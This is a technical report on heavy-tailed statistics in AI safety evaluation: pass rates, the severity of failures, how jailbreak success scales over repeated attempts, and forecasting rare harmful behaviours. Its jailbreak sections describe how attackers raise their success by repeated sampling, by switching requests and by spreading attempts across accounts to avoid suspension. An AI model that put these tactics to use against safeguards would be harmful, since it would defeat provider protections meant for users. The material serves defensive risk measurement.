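# Heavy-tailed measures in AI safety and what they mean for evaluation

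## What a heavy tail is and which measurements can have one

A quantity is heavy-tailed when rare, extreme values occur often enough to dominate its total and average. Insurance losses and war deaths are standard examples. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since no one person is tall enough to noticeably change a city's average. In AI safety, the distinction matters for interpreting safety tests, in which researchers run a model on a set of prompts or tasks and count failures, such as harmful answers or dangerous actions. Researchers usually report the results as a pass rate, which is the share of test cases in which the model shows no failure.

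Suppose Model A passes 99% of a safety test and Model B passes 99.9%. Over a million queries like those in the test, A fails about 10,000 times and B about 1,000 times. B therefore does less harm unless its failures are, on average, at least ten times as harmful as A's. We can't rule that out from the pass rates, because they don't measure how harmful each failure is. How plausible such a gap is depends on the tail of the distribution of harm per failure.

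### Definitions

The survival function of a quantity X is the probability that X exceeds a given value x, written P(X > x). For an exponential distribution with mean 1, it equals e^(−x), so each one-unit increase in x divides the probability by about 2.7. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its survival function falls more slowly than any exponential, however slowly that exponential falls. This means that e^(μx) × P(X > x) is unbounded as x grows, for every positive μ. All other distributions, including the normal and the exponential, are light-tailed. Usage varies between fields, and some authors reserve "heavy-tailed" for distributions with infinite variance, but this report uses the broader definition.

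In a power-law tail, the survival function (the probability of exceeding x) falls as x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. Doubling x divides this probability by 2^α anywhere in the tail. If losses follow a power law from $10 upwards, the fraction of losses above $10 that exceed $20 is the same as the fraction of losses above $1 million that exceed $2 million. The mean is infinite when α is 1 or less, and the variance is infinite when α is 2 or less. The Pareto distribution follows a power law over its whole range.

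A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, with some standard deviation σ. For large x, its survival function falls roughly as exp(−(ln x)²/2σ²). Because (ln x)² grows more slowly than any positive multiple of x, this tail eventually lies above every decaying exponential, which makes the lognormal heavy-tailed. The tail still falls faster than every power x^(−n), because x^(−n) equals e^(−n ln x) and (ln x)² grows faster than any multiple of ln x. All the lognormal's moments (the averages of X, X², X³ and so on) are therefore finite, so a heavy-tailed quantity can have a finite mean and variance.

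Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and of values above a high threshold, describes tails with a shape parameter, ξ. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) gives the usual interpretation, in which a positive ξ means a power-law tail with ξ = 1/α, zero means exponential decay, and a negative ξ means a tail that ends at a hard limit. The lognormal is heavy-tailed and also has ξ = 0, so an estimate of zero is evidence against a power law but does not rule out a heavy tail.

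### How much the worst 1% of events carry

For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the worst 1% of events account for about 5.6% of the total. These are the events above the threshold t where e^(−t) = 0.01, so t = ln 100, or about 4.6. Integrating x × e^(−x) from t upwards gives (t + 1) × e^(−t), which is about 5.6 × 0.01, or 0.056.

For a Pareto distribution with smallest value 1, the worst fraction p of events begins at x = p^(−1/α). If α exceeds 1, events above x carry a share x^(1−α) of the total, which equals p^(1−1/α). The worst 1% of events therefore carry 22% of the total when α = 1.5 (the cube root of 0.01) and 46% when α = 1.2 (the sixth root). For a lognormal, the share carried by the worst 1% is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below σ − 2.33.

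| Distribution of event size | Share of the total in the worst 1% of events |
|---|---|
| Power law, α = 3 | 4.6% |
| Exponential | 5.6% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% |
| Power law, α = 1.5 | 22% |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% |
| Power law, α = 1.2 | 46% |

The top row is correct, though it may look like a mistake. A power law with α = 3 is heavy-tailed, but its worst 1% of events carry a smaller share of the total than the exponential's do. Its share is larger only within about the worst 0.3%. Heavy tails are defined by their behavior in the limit, so how much the tail matters at any level an evaluator can observe depends on the distribution's parameters. For example, the lognormal with σ = 2 is more concentrated than the power law with α = 1.5, even though all the lognormal's moments are finite and the power law's variance is infinite.

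When independent terms follow a subexponential distribution, an extreme total nearly always comes from one extreme event. The chance that a sum of n such terms exceeds a very large x is close to n × P(X > x), where X is a single term, and this is also roughly the chance that the largest term exceeds x. *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) argues that this holds for the whole subexponential class, which includes both power laws and lognormals. The long-running argument over which of the two a dataset follows can therefore matter less for totals than it seems.

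The table also gives tail values at risk. Tail value at risk (TVaR) is the average of the worst given share of outcomes, and for the worst 1% it is 5.6 times the overall mean under the exponential and 46 times under the power law with α = 1.2. In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), the risk theorist Nassim Nicholas Taleb shows that under a power law the average loss beyond a high threshold is α/(α − 1) times the threshold, which is three times at α = 1.5 and six times at α = 1.2, however high the threshold. Under a normal distribution the ratio shrinks towards 1 as the threshold rises, so a loss that passes a high threshold usually passes it by little. Taleb concludes that under a power law no "typical" disaster exists, and that a yes-or-no forecast of one is a poor guide to the size of the loss; a pass/fail test result has the same yes-or-no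 form.

### What this does to sample averages

Suppose an evaluator averages the costs of 100 failures. The chance that the sample contains none of the worst 1% of failures is 0.99^100, or 37%. When that happens, the expected average is about 5% too low if costs follow an exponential distribution and about 46% too low if they follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.2. The evaluator may not be able to detect this error from the sample.

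When α lies between 1 and 2, more data reduce the error of the average, but slowly. Mark Newman's 2005 survey, *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, shows that the largest of n observations grows as n^(1/α) in the notation used here. Its contribution to the average is that value divided by n, and the error of the average shrinks at the same rate. Cutting the error tenfold takes 100 times as many observations when the variance is finite, 1,000 times as many at α = 1.5, and a million times as many at α = 1.2. At α of 1 or below, the average does not settle on a fixed value however many observations are added. Any finite sample still has a finite average, but it can differ enormously from one sample to the next.

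When losses have a long tail but a finite mean, one still needs the expected loss to compare Model A with Model B. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that, where losses have a long tail, the tail summarises what matters and mean performance does not. However, a small sample gives a poor estimate of expected loss, and a pass rate does not estimate it at all.

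### Frequency, variation, severity and total loss

Most safety tests measure how often failures occur. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on proportions of binary outcomes.

Two models with the same overall failure rate can differ in how their failures are spread across queries. The elicitation probability is the chance that one output sampled for a fixed query shows the behaviour under test, and it can vary from query to query. Of two models with a 99% pass rate, one might have a 1% chance of failing on every query, while the other might always fail on 1% of queries and never on the rest. If a user sends one query 100 times, the first model has a 63% chance of failing at least once, whichever query it is. For the second model, repeating the query doesn't change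 whether it fails.

Severity is how bad a failure is once it has happened. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and Yu and colleagues found a principled justification for the levels in just 14. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of errors in language models with downloadable weights, shows that ignoring severity can hide differences between models. It uses a measure from seismology, the slope b, to describe how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Ministral-14B and another model had the same error rate, 58.6%, but their slopes differed by 0.47. This means that each added point of severity reduces the number of errors by a factor about three times larger in one model than in the other (10^0.47 ≈ 3).

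Total loss combines all of this with the amount of use. Yu and colleagues work through an example for copyright claims against a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. They multiply:

- a 0.6% benchmark failure rate;
- a 1% share of relevant adversarial queries;
- a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to litigation;
- 3.6 million queries a year;
- damages of $31,591 per case.

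The product is about $14,000 a year, which they round to the nearest order of magnitude, $10,000, and present as an illustration. This figure corresponds to 0.43 lawsuits a year, so if cases arise independently, roughly two years in three would have no lawsuits.

The damages figure is a mean on a logarithmic scale. For a lognormal distribution, this is the median, and the ordinary mean is larger by a factor of e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. The high-severity case, two standard deviations above the mean on the log scale, is $2.9 million, which implies a σ of about 2.26. If damages are lognormal with that spread, the ordinary mean is about $400,000 and the expected yearly loss is about $175,000, nearly 13 times the first estimate. The largest 1% of awards would account for 47% of the total.

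The same factor applies to Models A and B. If every failure of A costs $10 and B's failures have lognormal costs with a median of $10, B loses its tenfold advantage once σ passes about 2.15, which is just below the σ of the copyright damages. If B's costs instead follow a Pareto distribution starting at $10, the ranking reverses only when α falls below 1.11. So a tail must be very heavy to outweigh a tenfold difference in frequency, and only B's costs can have it. If both models' failures have the same cost distribution with a finite mean, B does a tenth of the expected harm whatever the value of α.

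The frequency of failures also affects the largest losses, within limits. When severity follows a power law, a tenfold cut in failures makes any given enormous loss about ten times less likely but leaves α unchanged. The largest loss expected in a year shrinks by a factor of 10^(1/α), or about 6.8 when α = 1.2. How much a high pass rate shows about harm therefore depends largely on the severity of failures.

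### Why a pass rate cannot be heavy-tailed

Pass rates and failure probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Their survival function, the probability of exceeding a given value, reaches zero at 1 and so falls below every exponential. *Rare-event Probability Estimation via Empirical Likelihood Maximization* (2013) states the general rule that any distribution with bounded support, meaning a limited range of possible values, is light-tailed. Failure probabilities can still be extremely uneven across queries, and a few queries can account for nearly all failures, but "heavy-tailed" is strictly the wrong word for that unevenness.

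A quantity derived from a probability can have a heavy tail. Suppose the probability p that a single attempt at a harmful request succeeds is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across requests. For any one request with p above zero, the number of attempts until success has a light tail. Across requests, however, the chance that the first n attempts all fail is the average of (1 − p)^n over p, which equals 1/(n + 1), a power law with α = 1. The average success probability is one half, yet the average number of attempts until success is infinite, because a few requests with p close to zero need a huge number of attempts. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* describes the general mechanism, in which the reciprocal of a quantity that can come arbitrarily close to zero often has a power-law tail. If no request had a success probability below one in a million, the tail would become exponential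 after some millions of attempts.

Harm per failure is the other obvious candidate. It too has a ceiling, because an accident can only do a finite amount of damage, so by the strict rule it is light-tailed. In practice, the height of the ceiling is what matters. Under the power law with α = 1.2 and no ceiling, the worst 1% of events account for 46% of the total. Excluding all values more than a million times the smallest lowers that share only to 43%, but excluding those more than 100 times the smallest lowers it to 15%.

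War deaths are a real-world example of the same problem. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) covers 565 armed conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, and finds a tail so heavy that the mean looks infinite. The true mean must be finite because the world's population is finite. In *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) propose a method for such cases. They apply a logarithmic transformation that removes the data's upper limit, fit the tail with extreme value theory, and convert the result back to obtain a finite mean.

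### How a change of scale changes the tail

Let Y follow an exponential distribution with rate λ, so that P(Y > y) = e^(−λy), and let X = e^Y. Then P(X > x) = P(Y > ln x) = e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ). Y is light-tailed, but X follows a power law with α = λ. Taking the logarithm of X gives Y again, so the two variables measure the same events on different scales.

An earthquake's magnitude is the logarithm of the amplitude of ground motion, so an exponential tail in magnitude is a power law in amplitude. What the slope b in *ERRORQUAKE* implies about the tail of harm similarly depends on how severity scores relate to harm. If each additional point meant ten times the harm, b would be the tail exponent of harm, but if each point added a fixed amount of harm, the same scores would describe an exponential tail. Yu and colleagues found that benchmarks with graded severity often give no justification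 for the spacing of their grades, and no one can work out the tail of harm from the grades without knowing that spacing.

Measuring total harm requires a scale on which harms add up, such as dollars or deaths, but not their logarithms. Estimating the shape of a tail can require a different scale. In Zhou's data, toxicity scores bounded at 1 looked heavy-tailed until a logit transformation, log(s/(1 − s)), removed the bound.

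## How jailbreak success grows with repeated attempts

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request. Because a model's output is partly random, an attacker who fails once may succeed on a later attempt. Researchers measure the effect of repeated attempts with the attack success rate at N, or ASR@N, which is the average share of harmful requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. ASR@1 is one minus the pass rate of a test that tries each request once. Attackers can automate thousands of attempts, so evaluators want to predict ASR@N at large N from a test with small N.

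Let ASR@N be the share of requests jailbroken within N attempts. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that −log(ASR@N) fell along a nearly straight line on logarithmic axes as N grew, which indicates a power law, −log(ASR@N) ≈ a × N^(−b). The experimenters used this power law to predict success rates from a tenth of the samples, which made forecasting look feasible. When ASR@N is high, −log(ASR@N) is almost equal to 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests for which every attempt failed, so this share shrinks roughly as a power of N.

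### Exponential for each request, a power law for the average

A simple calculation suggests that the share should shrink much faster. If attempts on a given request are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially with N. At p = 5%, 100 attempts would all fail only 0.6% of the time.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) checked this against data from the 2024 experiments, which covered 159 requests from HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For each individual request, −log of the success rate fell exponentially, but the average over the same requests followed a power law for every model but one.

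The explanation is that p varies between requests. Easy requests fall in the first few attempts, and the ones left over are harder, so progress slows even though no single request has become any harder. Whether the slowdown produces a power law depends on how many requests have a p close to zero. For large N, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−Np), which is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/N. Only the density of p near zero therefore matters. If that density has the form C × p^(b−1), then averaging e^(−Np) over it gives

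1 − ASR@N ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. Schaeffer and colleagues proved this, and also the converse under mild conditions: a power law with exponent b can arise only if the density of p has this shape near zero. The uniform spread of p in the previous section is the case b = 1. When b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so nearly unbreakable requests pile up there.

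The fitted exponents for six models were all well below 1 and ranged from 0.26 for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.49 for GPT-4o mini. With an exponent of 0.49, halving −log(ASR@N) takes about four times as many attempts, and with 0.26 it takes about 15 times as many.

The exception was Llama 3 8B, on which success rose faster than any power law. Attackers jailbroke the model on all 159 requests within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very resistant requests to slow the rise in average success.

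Nobody has shown why the other models have such a group. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose items with a spread of difficulty, and that researchers pay more attention to datasets that show a striking pattern. If either conjecture is right, the exponent partly reflects how people assemble or select benchmarks.

### A worked example

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this idea into a forecasting method called SABER. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across requests. This is a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, with two parameters, α and β, and its density near zero is proportional to p^(α−1). The average of (1 − p)^N then has an exact form,

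1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β+N) / Γ(α+β+N)],

and for large N this simplifies to

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α).

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations, so the average single-attempt success probability is α/(α+β), or 9.1%. The constant Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69, so the approximation gives 73.2% at 100 attempts, against an exact 73.6%. The approximation is useless at N = 1, where it gives a negative success rate. The table compares the exact values with those for a hypothetical model on which every request has the same 9.1% chance of success on each attempt.

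| Attempts per request | ASR@N, Beta spread (α = 0.4, β = 4) | ASR@N, every request at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.99% |

Both models have a 90.9% pass rate on a single-attempt test. After 100 attempts per request, one model has resisted every attempt on about a quarter of requests, and the other on practically none.

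In the Beta model, the remaining requests also get harder on average as attempts accumulate. Among requests that have failed n times, p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β + n. The average chance that the next attempt succeeds therefore falls from 9.1% at the start to 0.4% after 100 failures and 0.004% after 10,000.

### Attempts until success

Let T be the number of attempts until the first success on a randomly chosen request. T exceeds n exactly when the first n attempts all fail, so its survival function is 1 − ASR@n. Under the Beta model, this function falls as n^(−α), so T has a power-law tail with exponent α.

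With α = 0.4, the mean of T is infinite, as it was for the uniform spread in the previous section. A request with success probability p takes 1/p attempts on average, and the average of 1/p over the Beta distribution is infinite whenever α is 1 or less.

A model can be unsafe even if the mean number of attempts needed to jailbreak it is infinite, because most requests succeed early. In the worked example, half succeed within 18 attempts, 90% within about 1,200, and 99% within about 370,000. Each tenfold cut in the number of requests still refused takes about 316 times as many attempts (10^(1/0.4)). An attacker who gives up at 10,000 attempts per request makes about 700 on average, and one who gives up at a million makes about 11,000. Nearly all of those attempts go to the few requests that are hardest to jailbreak.

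The heavy tail here helps the defender, because an extreme value is a request that the model keeps refusing through a very large number of attempts. In most other cases where people worry about heavy tails, such as financial losses, the extreme values are the harmful ones. For a given pass rate, the more the requests vary in how easily they can be jailbroken, the more of them the model will still refuse after a long attack.

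Feng and colleagues fitted the Beta model to 12 combinations of three automated attack methods, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges, which are classifiers that decide whether an answer is harmful. The fitted α ranged from 0.15 to 1.44 and was below 1 in ten of the 12, though one of those ten values was 0.99. Because α depends on the attack method, model and judge together, it makes little sense to speak of a model's tail exponent. With the same attack method and judge, for example, α was 0.16 against GPT-4.1-mini and 1.44 against Llama-3.1-8B.

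### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

To test the forecasts, Feng and colleagues drew 10,000 attempts per request, then used only 100 of them to predict ASR@1000. Across the 12 combinations, the average absolute error was 1.66 percentage points. Their introduction gives 1.25, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the individual results. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true value was 88.6%.

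The baseline method used each request's observed success rate as its true rate and had an average error of 12.04 points. It does badly because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable. Such a request may well have a 0.5% chance of success per attempt, in which case at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The Beta model uses the success rates across all requests to estimate how many of the requests with no observed successes have a small but nonzero chance of success.

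Fitting a straight line to the observed curve, as was done in 2024, is also less reliable than it looks. Ordinary regression assumes independent errors with equal variance, but Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that the estimates of ASR@N at different N come from the same samples and have different variances. The curve may also follow a power law only at values of N larger than those tested. They too fit a Beta distribution to the raw counts of successes and failures, and they take a larger share of their samples on the hardest requests, since those determine ASR@N at large N. They found that an earlier distribution-fitting method from Schaeffer and colleagues consistently underestimated success at large N.

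These forecasts matter because single-attempt results can be misleading even about which attack is more dangerous. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one of the methods that Feng and colleagues tested led another at a single attempt but had fallen behind by the 15th. The fitted distributions put their single-attempt success rates at 27% and 15%. After 1,000 attempts, the first method had succeeded on 75% of requests and the second on 93%. The first tends to work on a request either very often or hardly ever (α = 0.16, β = 0.44), so repeating it helps less. There are fewer requests on which the second almost never works. Feng and colleagues say at one point that a small α means that risk grows quickly with N, but by their own formula it means that risk grows slowly.

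Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report another reversal in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. On Vicuna-7B, a small open model, one method led another by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed it by 50 under new ones. This is weaker evidence about repetition, because they changed not only the number of attempts but also how one of the methods organised its search.

### Whether the tail is really a power law

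Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. He ran up to 10,000 attempts per request on small open models and measured the exponent separately at each number of attempts, N. The exponent rose from 0.1 at N = 2 to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off, whereas under a power law it should settle at a fixed value. There was a hint of this in the 2024 experiments, where GPT-4o's curve bent slightly below the straight line.

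Biroli instead models p as lognormally distributed across requests. A lognormal has less weight near zero than any power of p, so extremely resistant requests are rarer than under the Beta model and the surviving share falls ever more steeply on logarithmic axes. He fitted both models on up to 100 attempts and compared their forecasts up to 10,000. For two Qwen2.5 language models, the lognormal forecasts of the surviving share were off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta forecasts were off by about 1.7 for one and 1.9 for the other. For the smaller language model, the two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

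The mean number of attempts until success is finite under the lognormal model but infinite under the Beta model with α below 1. If p is lognormal, so is 1/p, which therefore has a finite mean. For Qwen2.5-7B, Biroli's fitted parameters imply a mean of about 380 attempts, compared with about 80 for a request of median difficulty.

The evidence favors Biroli at large N, though his tests cover only open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Nine of the 12 forecasts of ASR@1000 by Feng and colleagues were too low, which also fits his view, as expected if the true exponent keeps rising while their model holds it fixed. A Beta fit still seems good enough for extrapolating by a factor of ten. The infinite mean depends on extrapolating without limit, which no experiment supports.

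The number of attempts until success is heavy-tailed under either model. This requires only that, for every ε > 0, some fraction of requests have a per-attempt success probability p below ε. For those requests, all N attempts fail with probability at least (1 − ε)^N. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, the overall survival function falls more slowly than any exponential.

With a finite list of requests, the surviving share eventually falls exponentially, because once attackers have broken all but the hardest request, the share depends on that request alone. Biroli confirmed this by drawing random subsets of his requests and finding that the exponential phase began earlier in smaller subsets. This may also explain the result for Llama 3 8B, since attackers had reached the end of the list of 159 requests. A longer list might have contained requests that remained unbroken.

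Biroli explains the exponential growth reported in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) the same way. However, that paper describes slow polynomial growth under one kind of attack and exponential growth under another. An attack strong enough to raise every request's p well above zero would also produce exponential growth, regardless of the length of the list.

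Forecasts could also err in the opposite direction, because some requests may be unbreakable for a given attack, for instance if a filter always catches them. Feng and colleagues show that if a share π of requests has p = 0, ASR@N levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. No finite test can establish that p is exactly zero. A request that has failed 10,000 times could still have a p of up to about 0.03%, at 95% confidence, and at that rate it would probably succeed within a few thousand more attempts.

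### What the forecasts assume

All of these results depend on a judge correctly distinguishing harmful answers from harmless ones, and its errors add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful one will appear to fail on 63% of requests within 100 attempts, and on practically all of them within 1,000. False alarms also keep the measured p from falling below the false-alarm rate, so past a certain number of attempts the measured survival curve becomes exponential, regardless of the model's actual behavior.

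Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times each, without any jailbreak. A judge that counted any response without a refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for every request. A language model applying stricter criteria found at least one for 50% of the requests, and an informal check by hand found at least one for about 42%.

Biroli used two judges on the same answers. One flagged 4.4% of them as harmful and the other 0.3%. In a blind audit, people agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. On the smaller Qwen model, every request had succeeded after about 100 attempts according to the looser judge. According to the stricter one, some had still not succeeded after 10,000, and the fitted model estimated that the last would take about 20,000, about 200 times the looser judge's figure.

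Stricter judges can also miss harmful answers. In the audit, 3% of the answers that both judges had passed were harmful, with an interval from 1% to 9%. Both judges pass the great majority of answers, so if the audited sample is representative, they miss more harmful answers than they catch. The true p would then be higher than the estimate from either judge for at least some requests.

The formulas also assume that attempts are independent and that p stays fixed. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which the attacker learns from earlier failures. Such an attacker raises p over time, so a forecast based on independent attempts would be too low. Attempts can also be correlated. Biroli found that when many attempts share the same variant of a request, further attempts eventually add little to the chance of success, so 100 of them are less likely to produce a success than 100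 independent ones.

The results also depend on the set of requests, and Feng and colleagues describe their fitted parameters as properties of the requests they chose. Within HarmBench, the fits are fairly stable, since using only 80 of the 159 requests raised the average error from 1.7 to 2.1 points. But the fits may not carry over to a different set, which could have many more resistant requests or none.

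A less obvious assumption is that the attacker keeps trying the same request. Suppose instead that any harmful answer will do and that the attacker picks a new request at random for each attempt. Feng and colleagues show that the chance of all N attempts failing is then (β/(α+β))^N, which falls exponentially with N. In the worked example, this chance is 0.007% after 100 attempts, compared with 26% for an attacker who keeps trying one randomly chosen request. The resistant requests therefore give a model almost no protection unless the attacker wants a particular answer.

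Finally, the models of repeated attempts don't account for the provider noticing the attack. In the worked example, suspending an account after ten failed attempts would limit success to 41% per request, but an attacker with ten accounts could bring it back to 74%. Half the requests succeed within 18 attempts, so a provider who steps in only after hundreds of failures would prevent few jailbreaks.

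Little is known about how current frontier models behave under these conditions. The 2026 experiments by Feng, Biroli and Nguyen and their colleagues used small open models and GPT-4.1-mini, and Feng and colleagues left out models such as GPT-5.2 because of their cost. If newer models refuse more reliably, the requests that matter will have a lower p, and measuring it will take more attempts. With 10,000 samples per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, and they note that developers need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude larger. Ordinary use poses a different problem, because millions of people each send different queries and the danger lies in the rare ones on which a model is unusually likely to fail.

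## Estimating the worst query among millions from a small test set

When a model behaves safely on almost every query, most of the remaining risk can come from a few unusual ones. Suppose that 999,999 out of a million queries each have a one-in-a-billion chance of eliciting unsafe behavior, and the last has a 50% chance. If the model answers every query once, that last query accounts for over 99% of the expected failures. A random test of 1,000 of these queries has a 99.9% chance of leaving it out, and passing every query in such a test only puts an upper limit on the overall failure rate.

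*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to forecast how likely the worst query is to cause a failure, using queries on which the model did not fail. A query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the behavior, is informative even if no sampled output shows the behavior. If these probabilities range from one in a billion to one in ten thousand in a small test, a much larger set of similar queries may well include some above 1%.

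### Three measures of risk after release

Jones and colleagues define three risks for a model that will receive n queries:

- the worst-query risk, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries;
- the behavior frequency, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%;
- the aggregate risk, which is the chance that at least one output shows the behavior when the model answers each query once.

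If the queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). It can be high even when the worst-query risk and the share of queries above a threshold are negligible. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is also one in a million and no query comes near a 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

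All three can be computed from one curve, Q(n), which gives the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Q(n) is the forecast of worst-query risk. The behavior frequency is 1/n′, where Q(n′) = τ. For the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing n elicitation probabilities at random, using the test data for ordinary queries and the forecast curve for queries rarer than any in the test.

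### The straight-line fit

The forecast requires values of Q(n) for n far larger than the test set. Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from about −3.0 at one in a billion to 0.4 at 50% and 4.6 at 99%. It has no upper limit, so an extrapolated score always converts back into a probability below 1.

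Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that in the upper tail

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. This means that the scores have an exponential tail. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test, estimate S at each from its rank, and fit a and b by least squares.

A share 1/n of queries score above the level Q_ψ(n), so S = 1/n there. Substituting this into the line gives −log n = a × Q_ψ(n) + b, and therefore

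Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print log n − b instead of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with the plus sign. The error is probably only in the text, because a forecast made with the printed sign would not pass through the points used to fit it.

Converting the score back into a probability gives

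−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Because a is negative, −log Q(n) falls as a power of n. This power law applies as the number of queries grows, whereas the one in the previous section applied to repeated attempts at the same request. Under the straight-line assumption, 1/(−log p), which equals e^ψ, has a power-law tail with exponent −a.

The case for a straight line is partly theoretical. Extreme value theory shows that the maxima of many distributions approach one of three limiting forms. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an exponential tail, which is why Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. Their only argument for choosing the Gumbel form is an analogy with the scaling laws of model training, so the main evidence for it is that the forecasts worked.

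The log survival function may not be a straight line even if the Gumbel form is right for maxima. For example, the maxima of normally distributed scores approach a Gumbel distribution, but the log survival function of the scores curves steadily downwards. For a standard normal score, extrapolating along the tangent at the one-in-1,000 level gives a one-in-a-million score of 5.1, when the true value is 4.8, and a one-in-a-billion score of 7.2, when the true value is 6.0.

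### A worked example

Suppose the top query in a set of 100 has −log p = 20, and this value halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Then −log Q(n) = 20 × (n/100)^(−0.301), which corresponds to a = −3.32 and b = −14.56. The last column of the table averages over random sets of queries.

| Number of queries | −log p of the top query | p of the top query | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
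| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 29% | 99% |

An evaluator who sampled one output for each of 1,000 queries would see no failure 99.6% of the time. Among 100,000 queries from the same source, the worst query would fail about one time in 12, and sampling one output for each query would have a one-in-three chance of producing at least one failure. Only about one query in 7 million has an elicitation probability above 50%.

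The average elicitation probability over all queries is about 4.3 in a million. The worst 1 in 10,000 queries contribute 84% of that average, and ordinary queries contribute practically nothing. This is why the aggregate risk over 100 queries is much higher than 2 in a billion, the elicitation probability of the worst query in a typical set of 100. Nearly all of the aggregate risk comes from the small chance that the set includes a far worse query than usual.

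With the sign as printed, the formula would put the top query among 100 at 99.7% instead of 2 in a billion.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main tests, which concerned misuse, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries designed to elicit harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these as the test set and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. In most experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could compute directly from the model without sampling.

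They compared the method with a baseline that assumes −log p is lognormally distributed, which makes the scores ψ normal. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Straight-line fit | Lognormal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
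| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. So the method was usually fairly accurate but occasionally very wrong. The error fell by about 0.7 orders of magnitude when the test set grew from 100 queries to 1,000.

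The straight-line fit underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. A forecast equal to the true Q(n), the level that one query in n exceeds on average, would underestimate the risk about 63% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds that level. Jones and colleagues use 50% as the mark of an unbiased method. Measured against 63% instead, the straight-line forecasts tend to be too high, and the baseline's rate of underestimation is closer to the expected rate, though its errors are larger.

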